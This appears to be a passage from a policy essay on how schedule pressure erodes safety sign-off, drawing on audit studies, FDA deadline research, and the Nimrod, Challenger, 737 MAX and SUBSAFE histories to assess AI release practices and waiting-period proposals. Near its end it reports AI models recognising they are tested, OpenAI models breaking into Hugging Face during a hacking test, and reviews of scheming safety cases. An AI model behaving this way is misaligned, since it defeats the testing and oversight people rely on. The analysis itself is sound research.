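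A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion. The PCAOB's report on Deloitte (2026) found deficiencies in three of 64 audits, but warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong. METR likewise accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February Risk Report but not the evidence for it. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, adds that inspections are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. Deficiency rates also don't show why an auditor lacked evidence. Possible reasons include haste, poor training and honest disagreement about how much evidence was enough.

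The rates also depend on the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone produced the latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, and casts doubt on whether all four firms improved so much at once. The PCAOB's overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private. The post acknowledges that a more lenient regulator is a speculative explanation, and the firms had already been improving for a year.

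Disciplinary cases fell too, from 51 to 37 in 2025, while the value of penalties halved, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these numbers alone whether audits improved or the regulator became more lenient.

### Reputation, penalties and rotation

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. A large accounting firm has a valuable name and many clients, so one scandal could cost it more than any single client pays. Margheim and Pany found less harmful behaviour at the eight largest firms than at smaller ones, as one would expect if reputation matters. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better where a few firms dominate the market, but add that recent American history shows it is not enough without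 regulation.

The threat of punishment also seems to deter misconduct. In McNair's sample, 79 per cent of accountants admitted moving hours between tasks, which carried no penalty. Sixty per cent admitted accepting a weak explanation from a client, for which their firms would counsel them, and 21 per cent admitted premature sign-off, for which they could lose their jobs. But the same pattern would appear if accountants were less willing to confess to worse offences.

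Penalties can fail if nobody looks for violations. Gujarat could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but neither rule had kept reports honest. After rotation, an auditor still has a financial reason to be lenient if the new client also chooses and pays the auditor. Rotation also wastes what the auditor has learned about the previous client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who need time to understand a client's books, might do better with assignments of longer than a year.

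Fixing the fee has had mixed results too. In New York, stations couldn't compete on price, so leniency was one of the few ways left to attract customers. In Gujarat, a fixed fee was part of a successful reform, but the reform also stopped plants from choosing their auditors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

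### How well the comparison fits AI

The research on premature sign-off assumes a list of required steps. AI developers have such lists, and a manager can check whether staff ran every listed test, but experts haven't agreed on which tests would be enough. For example, Anthropic carried out its staff survey on Opus 4.6, but METR objected mainly to the survey's questions.

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Rerunning a random fifth of an AI developer's tests would catch invented scores, unreported failures and some mistakes in the settings, such as the mislabelled runs that Gray Swan found. It would not catch a mistake about what a test measures if the developer and the team rerunning the test both made it. It also would not help if the model recognised the test. Volkswagen's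 diesel cars would have passed at a second laboratory too, because their software detected emissions tests.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they were largely interchangeable. AI has a handful of established evaluators with different specialities, so a random draw might assign a cyberattack expert to test for scheming.

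Because there are few developers, each one also has more power over the evaluators it pays. An audit team in Gujarat could take on at most 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team would lose about 7 per cent of its work if one plant left. An evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

Having few evaluators could be an advantage, since a developer that wants a lenient one has fewer to choose from. The New York evidence suggests this could change as new evaluators enter the market and need their first clients. A developer can also decline to hire any evaluator. Plants in Gujarat had no such right, though about 30 per cent of those in the experiment failed to file a report in a given year.

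The fall in pollution also depended on what the regulator did with honest reports. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, and it usually reserved its harshest measures for plants far over the limit, which were the ones that cleaned up. By contrast, an outside evaluator's findings about an AI model normally go to the developer, which decides whether to release the model anyway.

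## What have deadlines done to approvals in medicine, aviation and spaceflight?

An AI developer chooses its own launch date, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a model got less scrutiny in order to meet it. The effect of deadlines is easier to measure in drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency has had deadlines for deciding on their applications. The current limits are six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. Researchers can check whether drugs approved just before a deadline turn out to have more safety problems than other drugs once patients take them.

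The FDA might hurry an approval even though it has no drugs to sell. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can quickly cut its funding. But the damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to emerge. An AI developer considering a delay faces much the same imbalance.

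### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the first comparison of this kind in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. In the figures first published, a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates were imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

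FDA officials disputed the result in the same journal. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues examined a longer run of approvals and more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines most affected the final stage of review, when reviewers settle the label and decide how to manage known risks. A drug that deserved approval might therefore reach patients without a needed warning.

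In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and allowed for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used an internal FDA database for *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Among 219 new drugs, they found no association between the timing of the review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. They concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

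But only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, and 30 received new boxed warnings. Suppose a third of the drugs were approved close to the deadline and this doubled their risk of withdrawal. On average, they would account for five or six of the 11 withdrawals, compared with three or four if the deadline made no difference. A study of this size could easily miss a gap of two drugs.

In 2017, Downing, Shah and colleagues counted a wider range of problems, including FDA safety notices about drugs already on sale. Their abstract appears in katheride's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 71 had at least one problem. Those approved near the deadline had problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. This effect is smaller and more believable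 than the one the 2008 study reported.

Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, so speed alone doesn't explain them. Perhaps the FDA gets through easy applications quickly and takes until near the deadline to decide hard ones. The difficulty of the drug would then explain both the approval near the deadline and the later problems, and an extra month might not have helped. Downing and colleagues allowed for the type of drug and the disease it treats, but these can't fully capture how hard an application was to judge.

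*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings. This is somewhat reassuring about the system as a whole, but the fees also paid for more reviewers. The extra staff could have improved most decisions while the deadline made the last-minute ones worse.

### The December rush

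Regulators also hurry to meet dates that aren't legal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that nearly 19 per cent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in Asian countries in the week before Lunar New Year. They didn't surge before either holiday in countries that don't celebrate it, so people were probably trying to finish work before a break.

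Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, although the American estimate was only borderline significant. The researchers checked several explanations other than rushed reviews. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December decision. The excess was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December.

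Cohen and colleagues also estimated that roughly 1,400 deaths a year were involved. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug, treated 20 per cent of the total as excess, and counted the 7.6 per cent of reports that involve a death. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000. Even the lower figure assumes that the suspected drug caused every reported death and that a less hurried review would have prevented the excess.

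A reviewer could meet a deadline just as quickly by rejecting a drug as by approving it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more tempting because they count as visible output, while nobody can see the harm that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients also protest against a rejection immediately, whereas an approved drug's side effects may take years to emerge.

### Patients who wait too long

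Congress created the deadlines because critics had complained for decades that the FDA was too slow, and some critics still say it is. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market organisation FEE, argues that the agency's incentives favour delay, because newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug it approves but not the people who die while it holds up a good one (the commentary's "invisible graveyard").

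The FDA's incentives are nearly the reverse of an AI developer's, since the FDA takes the blame for a bad approval and earns nothing from sales. Excessive caution at the FDA is also compatible with the deadline studies, because an agency could be too cautious for most of a review and too hasty in the last few weeks, when it risks a penalty for lateness.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, total harm was lowest when that chance was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer it was lowest between 1.2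 and 1.5 per cent, which is stricter than the usual standard.

An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) shows where the difference comes from. On a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), they rated side effects at 0.07, pancreatic cancer at 0.71 and prostate cancer at 0.05. Rejecting a drug that works against pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one. By this method, the usual threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer.

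If half of all candidates work, as they assume, about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed their most lenient threshold would do nothing. Patients with no other treatment might reasonably accept that. They would also be the people who gained from the drugs that worked, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never used it.

The calculation makes blanket complaints about caution or haste hard to defend, because the right standard depends on what people lose by waiting. It doesn't show that reviewers spend too long looking for rare dangers, since it covers only how much proof is needed that a drug works and assumes the same level of side effects for every disease.

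### Nimrod: a safety case with open hazards

Drug statistics can show that late decisions turn out worse, but not how competent people come to make them. Accident investigators can learn more about how this happens because they can read the files and question the people who signed off.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (*The Nimrod Review*, extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

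BAE Systems carried out the Nimrod safety assessment between 2001 and 2005, long after the aircraft had entered service, and the work cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The company was supposed to identify what could destroy the aircraft, judge how serious each hazard was and show how to control it. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a possible fire around a hot-air duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified", and Haddon-Cave thought this duct had probably ignited the fuel. BAE Systems said nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

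At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards were still open, but the signers could have learned this from the reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed employee to the key meeting, then approved the work without having read the reports. The project team also signed, having left the task to a fairly junior person with too little supervision.

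Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a form to fill in. That November, a duct burst on another Nimrod, which he called a missed "wake up call". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* takes its title from his criticism of a culture that produced documents instead of safety.

BAE Systems rushed the Nimrod's safety case, and the armed forces were under pressure to save money. But the aircraft was already flying, so no launch depended on the signatures. People can also sign too soon because the task is tedious and they think they know the answer.

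BAE Systems later accepted responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly" in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers who had read the evidence argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. They worked at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and they raised their objections in a teleconference with NASA. Freezing weather was forecast, and cold made the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints slower to spring back into place. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

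The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident heard that Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the company's evidence, and Thiokol asked for time to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and one of them signed a recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

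A contractor would normally have had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but on the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers had to show that it wasn't. Their data weren't good enough to prove this, because the worst leakage past the seals had occurred on the coldest flight, but some had also occurred on a warm one. The same evidence would have supported a delay if NASA had asked for proof of safety. The launch had already slipped several times, so another postponement would have been embarrassing.

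### How damage came to look normal

In her 1996 study of the Challenger launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to a *normalisation of deviance* rather than to managers knowingly gambling on a danger. People gradually come to treat a departure from their own safety standards as acceptable because nothing terrible has happened yet.

The space shuttle's O-rings were not supposed to erode. When engineers found erosion after early flights, they recorded it openly, analysed it and judged that the shuttle could tolerate it. After the shuttle flew again and returned safely, similar damage seemed like something they understood, and slightly worse damage seemed like a small extension of it. By January 1986, NASA had properly approved many decisions to fly with a fault that the shuttle's original design did not allow.

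The shuttle programme's 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would be 38 per cent.

In Vaughan's account, the managers followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe. Barkett and colleagues contrast this with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a rule and decide to break it. The schedule still mattered in Vaughan's account, because for years before that night it had shaped what counted as a good reason to stop. This is close to the moral seduction that Moore and colleagues describe in auditors. But Vaughan finds the cause in an organisation's routines more than in anyone's personal stake, so a disinterested signer would help less if that person worked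 from the same file.

These explanations would leave different evidence. If managers gave in to pressure, they would have privately thought the risk was greater than they stated in the opinion they signed. If the standard had drifted, their private and official opinions would match, and the change would be visible only by comparing the current criteria with those of a few years earlier.

Each explanation covers only part of that night. Normalisation helps explain why NASA's managers found the warning so surprising. Ordinary pressure from an important customer seems to explain better than normalisation why Thiokol's managers reversed their advice the same evening, with no new data and over their own engineers' objections.

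### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Commercial pressure affected the design of Boeing's 737 MAX long before regulators had to certify it. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, the A320neo, Boeing took the faster and cheaper option of modifying its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. If regulators accepted the MAX as a version of the existing model, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

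The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. At first it was a minor system for rare, steep climbs. Boeing then gave it more power and let it act on a single sensor, and at each stage assessors judged the change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots couldn't overcome it, and 346 people died.

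The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues report that congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about the certification. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, even though the MAX version differed in important ways.

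Boeing had surveyed its representatives in 2016, and the US House committee that investigated the crashes obtained the results. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. They answered before the MAX was certified, so hindsight can't have influenced their replies. But the survey didn't link the pressure to MCAS, and without similar figures from other manufacturers it is impossible to say whether 39 per cent is unusual.

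Delegation had generally worked well for decades, and Barkett and colleagues think this contributed to the problem because trust had replaced independent checking. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification, but the AI company employees who sign off on a release under the procedures described earlier act only for their company.

### Applying the history to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way as NASA and Boeing. They describe four causes, which they also find in the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island:

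- pressure to produce
- false reassurance from past success
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from the people in charge
- oversight that gradually loses its independence

In their view, all four are already present at the leading AI developers, so a company could complete every safety procedure and still approve a dangerous model.

Some evidence from AI companies fits this pattern. Anthropic became less confident in successive rule-outs, and OpenAI executives reportedly cited the release schedule when staff warned them about monitoring.

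The claim that the burden of proof has shifted to those who want caution is too sweeping. It fits OpenAI's launch of its GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' vague doubts, but the company's treatment of Astra and its 30-minute rule for serious alerts both put the burden on those who wanted to carry on. As evidence that some warnings never reach decision-makers, Barkett and colleagues rely partly on the public departures of safety researchers, who are not a representative sample. Three Mile Island is a poor guide to approval decisions because the trouble there arose from operators' habits in a plant that was already running.

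A deeper problem with the comparison is that AI developers have few settled standards to deviate from, whereas NASA had a clear rule that the seals should not erode. When Anthropic changed the pass mark on its virus test after consulting experts, it may have been correcting a bad threshold or relaxing a good one, and outsiders have no agreed standard for judging which. Barkett and colleagues recognise this gap and think it makes matters worse, because whatever companies currently do becomes the baseline.

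Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from many of the same accidents. In safety engineering, a system can fail even when every part works as designed, because of how the parts interact. They regard benchmark scores, and even measures of alignment, as tests of one part. In one of their examples, hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used past spending to measure how ill people were. Spending had been lower for Black patients than for other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

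That example supports Bowkis and colleagues' point about proxies, since careful people measured the wrong thing without noticing. Kroll and colleagues are less helpful on capability thresholds because they reject questions about hypothetical future AI as a distraction, yet developers have to make decisions about some abilities before anyone has used them to do harm. Neither paper tests its argument on a set of AI releases.

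### Accidents without a comparison group

The Challenger engineers might have won their argument if they had included flights with undamaged O-rings. The discussion that night centred on flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The link with temperature became clear only when the commission later added the 17 flights with no damage. O-rings had been damaged on just three of the 20 flights with O-ring temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below.

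Histories of disasters also usually leave out the uneventful cases. If managers overrule a warning in nine out of ten large engineering projects, investigators will find an overruled warning before about nine out of ten disasters, even if the warnings don't predict disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were so detailed, and they accept that the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The patterns could be dangerous everywhere, or they could be common in organisations that never have a serious accident.

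For Challenger, the useful comparisons would be shuttle flights that NASA launched over an engineer's objection without harm, and flights that it postponed. For the MAX, the comparisons would be aircraft that company employees certified under the same system and that flew safely for decades. Safety cases for other military aircraft of the Nimrod's generation would show whether it was unusual to leave a large share of hazards open. If most of those safety cases were just as bad, the Nimrod's would still be a disgrace, but it would be a poor predictor of which aircraft would catch fire.

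The drug studies come closest to what researchers need for AI, because they include every approval in a period, whether or not anything went wrong. An equivalent study of AI would need a record, made before each release, of how long testing lasted, who wanted more time and whether a rival was about to launch. If 5 per cent of unhurried releases and 10 per cent of hurried ones later had a serious safety problem, researchers would need more than 400 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could use fewer releases by counting smaller and more frequent failures, such as safeguards that a developer had to repair within a month of launch, much as Downing and colleagues counted safety notices as well as withdrawals.

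## How could a developer change the way it decides?

In the Thursday example, the specialist who wanted three more weeks of testing was asking the company to postpone a launch three days away. If nobody could have used the model for another month anyway, the extra testing would have cost little more than the specialists' wages. Several recent proposals would create that situation by making developers wait a fixed time before using a new model.

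### A fixed wait before use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that developers wait a set number of calendar days before using a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training, for anything except safety testing. The wait would start after the developer sends an auditor the checkpoint's *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact contents. The auditor could later compare hashes, which would make it hard for the developer to test one version and use another.

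Lawmakers would set the length of the wait. It would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model has a memory, take longer to surface in more capable models. The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

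Developers could keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testers to examine.

Dario Amodei's proposal, published on 30 November 2026, has a longer wait but covers less. He wants a law under which a much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait would not stop staff from using the model for other work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

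A compulsory wait temporarily lowers *D*, the cost of delay. In the earlier example, the developer skipped a round of testing worth $20 million to it because the delay would have cost $50 million. During the wait, the developer would pay only for the testing itself, perhaps $2 million, so it has a good reason to run the round. Once the wait ends, further delay would again cost $50 million, so the wait has to last at least as long as the useful tests.

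*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the European Union's code of practice, which considers at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) appropriate for most severe risks and testing methods. Ten or 14 days looks short by that standard. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active testing.

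*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the effect of Amodei's proposal using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock mean this as a criticism, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. But a short delay is partly good news for the narrower goal of preventing hasty sign-off. Testers would get two months with each major model while development slowed only fairly modestly, so developers would have less reason to evade the rule.

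### How the days could go to waste

The waiting period runs even if no one is testing, so a developer could file the hash, give its testers the model on the eighth day and still deploy it on the eleventh. It could also schedule every launch for the first permitted day, and the specialists would face the same kind of deadline as before. To prevent this, the rule would have to guarantee testers access to the model and computing power from the first day, and let the signer extend the waiting period without special justification.

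Software developers already use a similar delay. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside code a project relies on, now waits at least three days after a new version appears. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) cites a review of 21 attacks in which people usually caught the malicious version within hours. That delay works because other people install and inspect the code in the meantime, but only the developer's testers would be using an AI model during its delay. GitHub's product manager also concedes that the delay does little against dormant backdoors, and a scheming model would be more like one of those.

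GitHub lets fixes for known security flaws through immediately, but Wang's rule, read strictly, would delay them. If testers found a flaw on the ninth day and engineers retrained the model to remove it, the new version would have a new hash and so would have to wait another ten days. A developer might then prefer to leave a minor flaw unfixed.

A wait also doesn't make the testing itself safe. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking ability. Both proposals would allow such a test on the first day. A wait that covered only public release would do even less. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company can keep using its strongest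 model to build the next one while outsiders have no chance to find its faults.

A voluntary wait is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's dates, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from its 14-day rule, and what counts as capabilities research. Filing a hash with an auditor would make the dates checkable. The two kinds of research would still be hard to separate, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for both.

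Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. They seem to have used the delay productively, but it is hard to say how much safer the company became without knowing how serious the issues were.

### Deciding what counts before the results arrive

Extra days don't help a signer who hasn't decided what to do about an unclear result. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that testers told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. (The model it later held back was a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra.)

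Before testing starts, a developer could write down which tests it will run, how many times, and which scores lead to which decision. It could also list the acceptable reasons for discarding a run, such as a crashed server, so that nobody could invent one after seeing a bad score. This deals with optional stopping, and it makes moral seduction harder because people decide how to interpret the results before they know which interpretation they want. Staff surveys would use neutral questions like those METR suggested, and the company would use the same rule to follow up on reassuring and worrying answers.

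There is some evidence from medicine that this works. Researchers running large heart-disease trials for the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute have had to register their main outcome in advance since about 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found that 17 of 30 trials published before then reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care had also improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help.

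Fixed rules could stop a young field from learning, however. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, acknowledged that companies' early commitments were often vague and poorly justified, but thought rough rules that companies keep revising were the best hope of reducing risk quickly. Developers could keep the rules fixed for each model and revise them between models, so that a change made after one model's scores are in would apply only to the next.

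A developer can still evade its own criteria by setting them low or by choosing tests it expects the model to pass. Models can also become too capable for a test to measure between when the company writes the rule and when it applies it, as happened with Opus 4.6. So the rule needs a default for inconclusive tests, such as treating the model as over the threshold, as OpenAI has done.

If a specialist still disagrees with the draft assessment, the developer could let them attach a one-page dissent, send it unedited to the signer and the board, and require the signer to answer it in writing. An executive could still overrule the specialist, but couldn't later claim not to have known about the objection.

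### A safety head with a veto

A company could go further and give its head of safety the power to stop a launch, with any appeal going to the board. Anthropic's written policy already gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a similar power, though it includes no right of appeal. The veto's usefulness depends on who pays its holder, and how. If a safety head owns $20 million of company shares and a month's delay would lower the share price by 5 per cent, using the veto would cost them $1 million. The board could instead pay the safety head a fixed salary, decide on their promotion itself and require that no one dismiss them without its consent.

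The US Navy built a system of this kind after losing the submarine Thresher and the 129 people on board in April 1963. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater. During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found about 14 per cent of them substandard. The submarine went to sea with the rest untested. At the same rate, about 400 of those would also have been substandard.

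The programme that followed, SUBSAFE, divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the requirements, and managers may choose only among options it accepts. A safety office audits the work and requires recorded measurements or test results for each critical part rather than an engineer's assurance.

From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Chance can't plausibly explain this drop, but better submarines probably explain some of it, since most of the earlier losses came before 1945.

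Under SUBSAFE, overhauls that had taken about nine months could take 36, and the Navy needed its submarines at sea. In 1966, within three years of creating the rule, the Navy granted an exception to save time. Its most senior officer approved a shortened overhaul for Scorpion and deferred the SUBSAFE work. Scorpion later sank with its crew of 99. Nobody has established why, so it is impossible to say whether the deferred work would have saved them.

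People can also falsify the evidence. At a foundry in Washington State that cast steel for submarine hulls, a metallurgist faked strength tests for more than 30 years before the company discovered it in 2017. She told investigators she thought it was "stupid" that the Navy required a test at −100°F (−73°C).

### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to copy parts of the Navy's approach after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam had struck the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

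The new arrangement faced a public test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later, before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two officials recorded their objection but did not appeal, because they thought the danger was to the vehicle rather than the crew. Discovery flew safely.

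Critics of vetoes can fairly cite this case, since the person at the top decided anyway, partly because of the schedule. But the process was considerably better than on the night before Challenger's launch, because the objection reached the person who decided, he gave his reasons in public, and everyone knew the decision was his. An AI company could adopt these practices without giving anyone an absolute veto.

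The shuttle's later record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. All 22 flights after Columbia returned safely, but only two of the first 113 had ended in disaster. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three even if nothing had changed. The shuttle was grounded for about two and a half years after the accident, mainly for engineering work and not because of the new authority.

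Safety is also easier to assess for SUBSAFE than for an AI company. The program covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it surface after a flood, and engineers broadly agree on how to test steel and pipes. A technical authority at an AI company would first have to write requirements for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. Its head could refuse to approve a model, but might struggle to say what evidence would change that decision.

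### Checking the company as well as the model

An outside reviewer could ask whether a company has any of these protections. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did so in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it was sufficiently aware of its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the best humans. It then argued from test results that Gemini lacked these abilities.

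The six reviewers set out to show that the model was not safe to use, to counter the developer's natural wish to confirm that it was. They found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to notice that it needed to change a configuration file, so they counted only about three distinct tests. They also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million without anyone hiding anything, after a faulty software update sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes.

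The reviewers' broadest objection was that Google DeepMind's safety case covered only the model. Safety engineers often want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Developers in aviation and nuclear power therefore also have to show that their organisation is sound. Google DeepMind had listed economic incentives to weaken oversight as a gap in its argument. But the reviewers found no governance structure in the safety case that gave people defined rights to escalate a concern or veto a decision, and so would stop commercial pressure from overriding a safety judgement.

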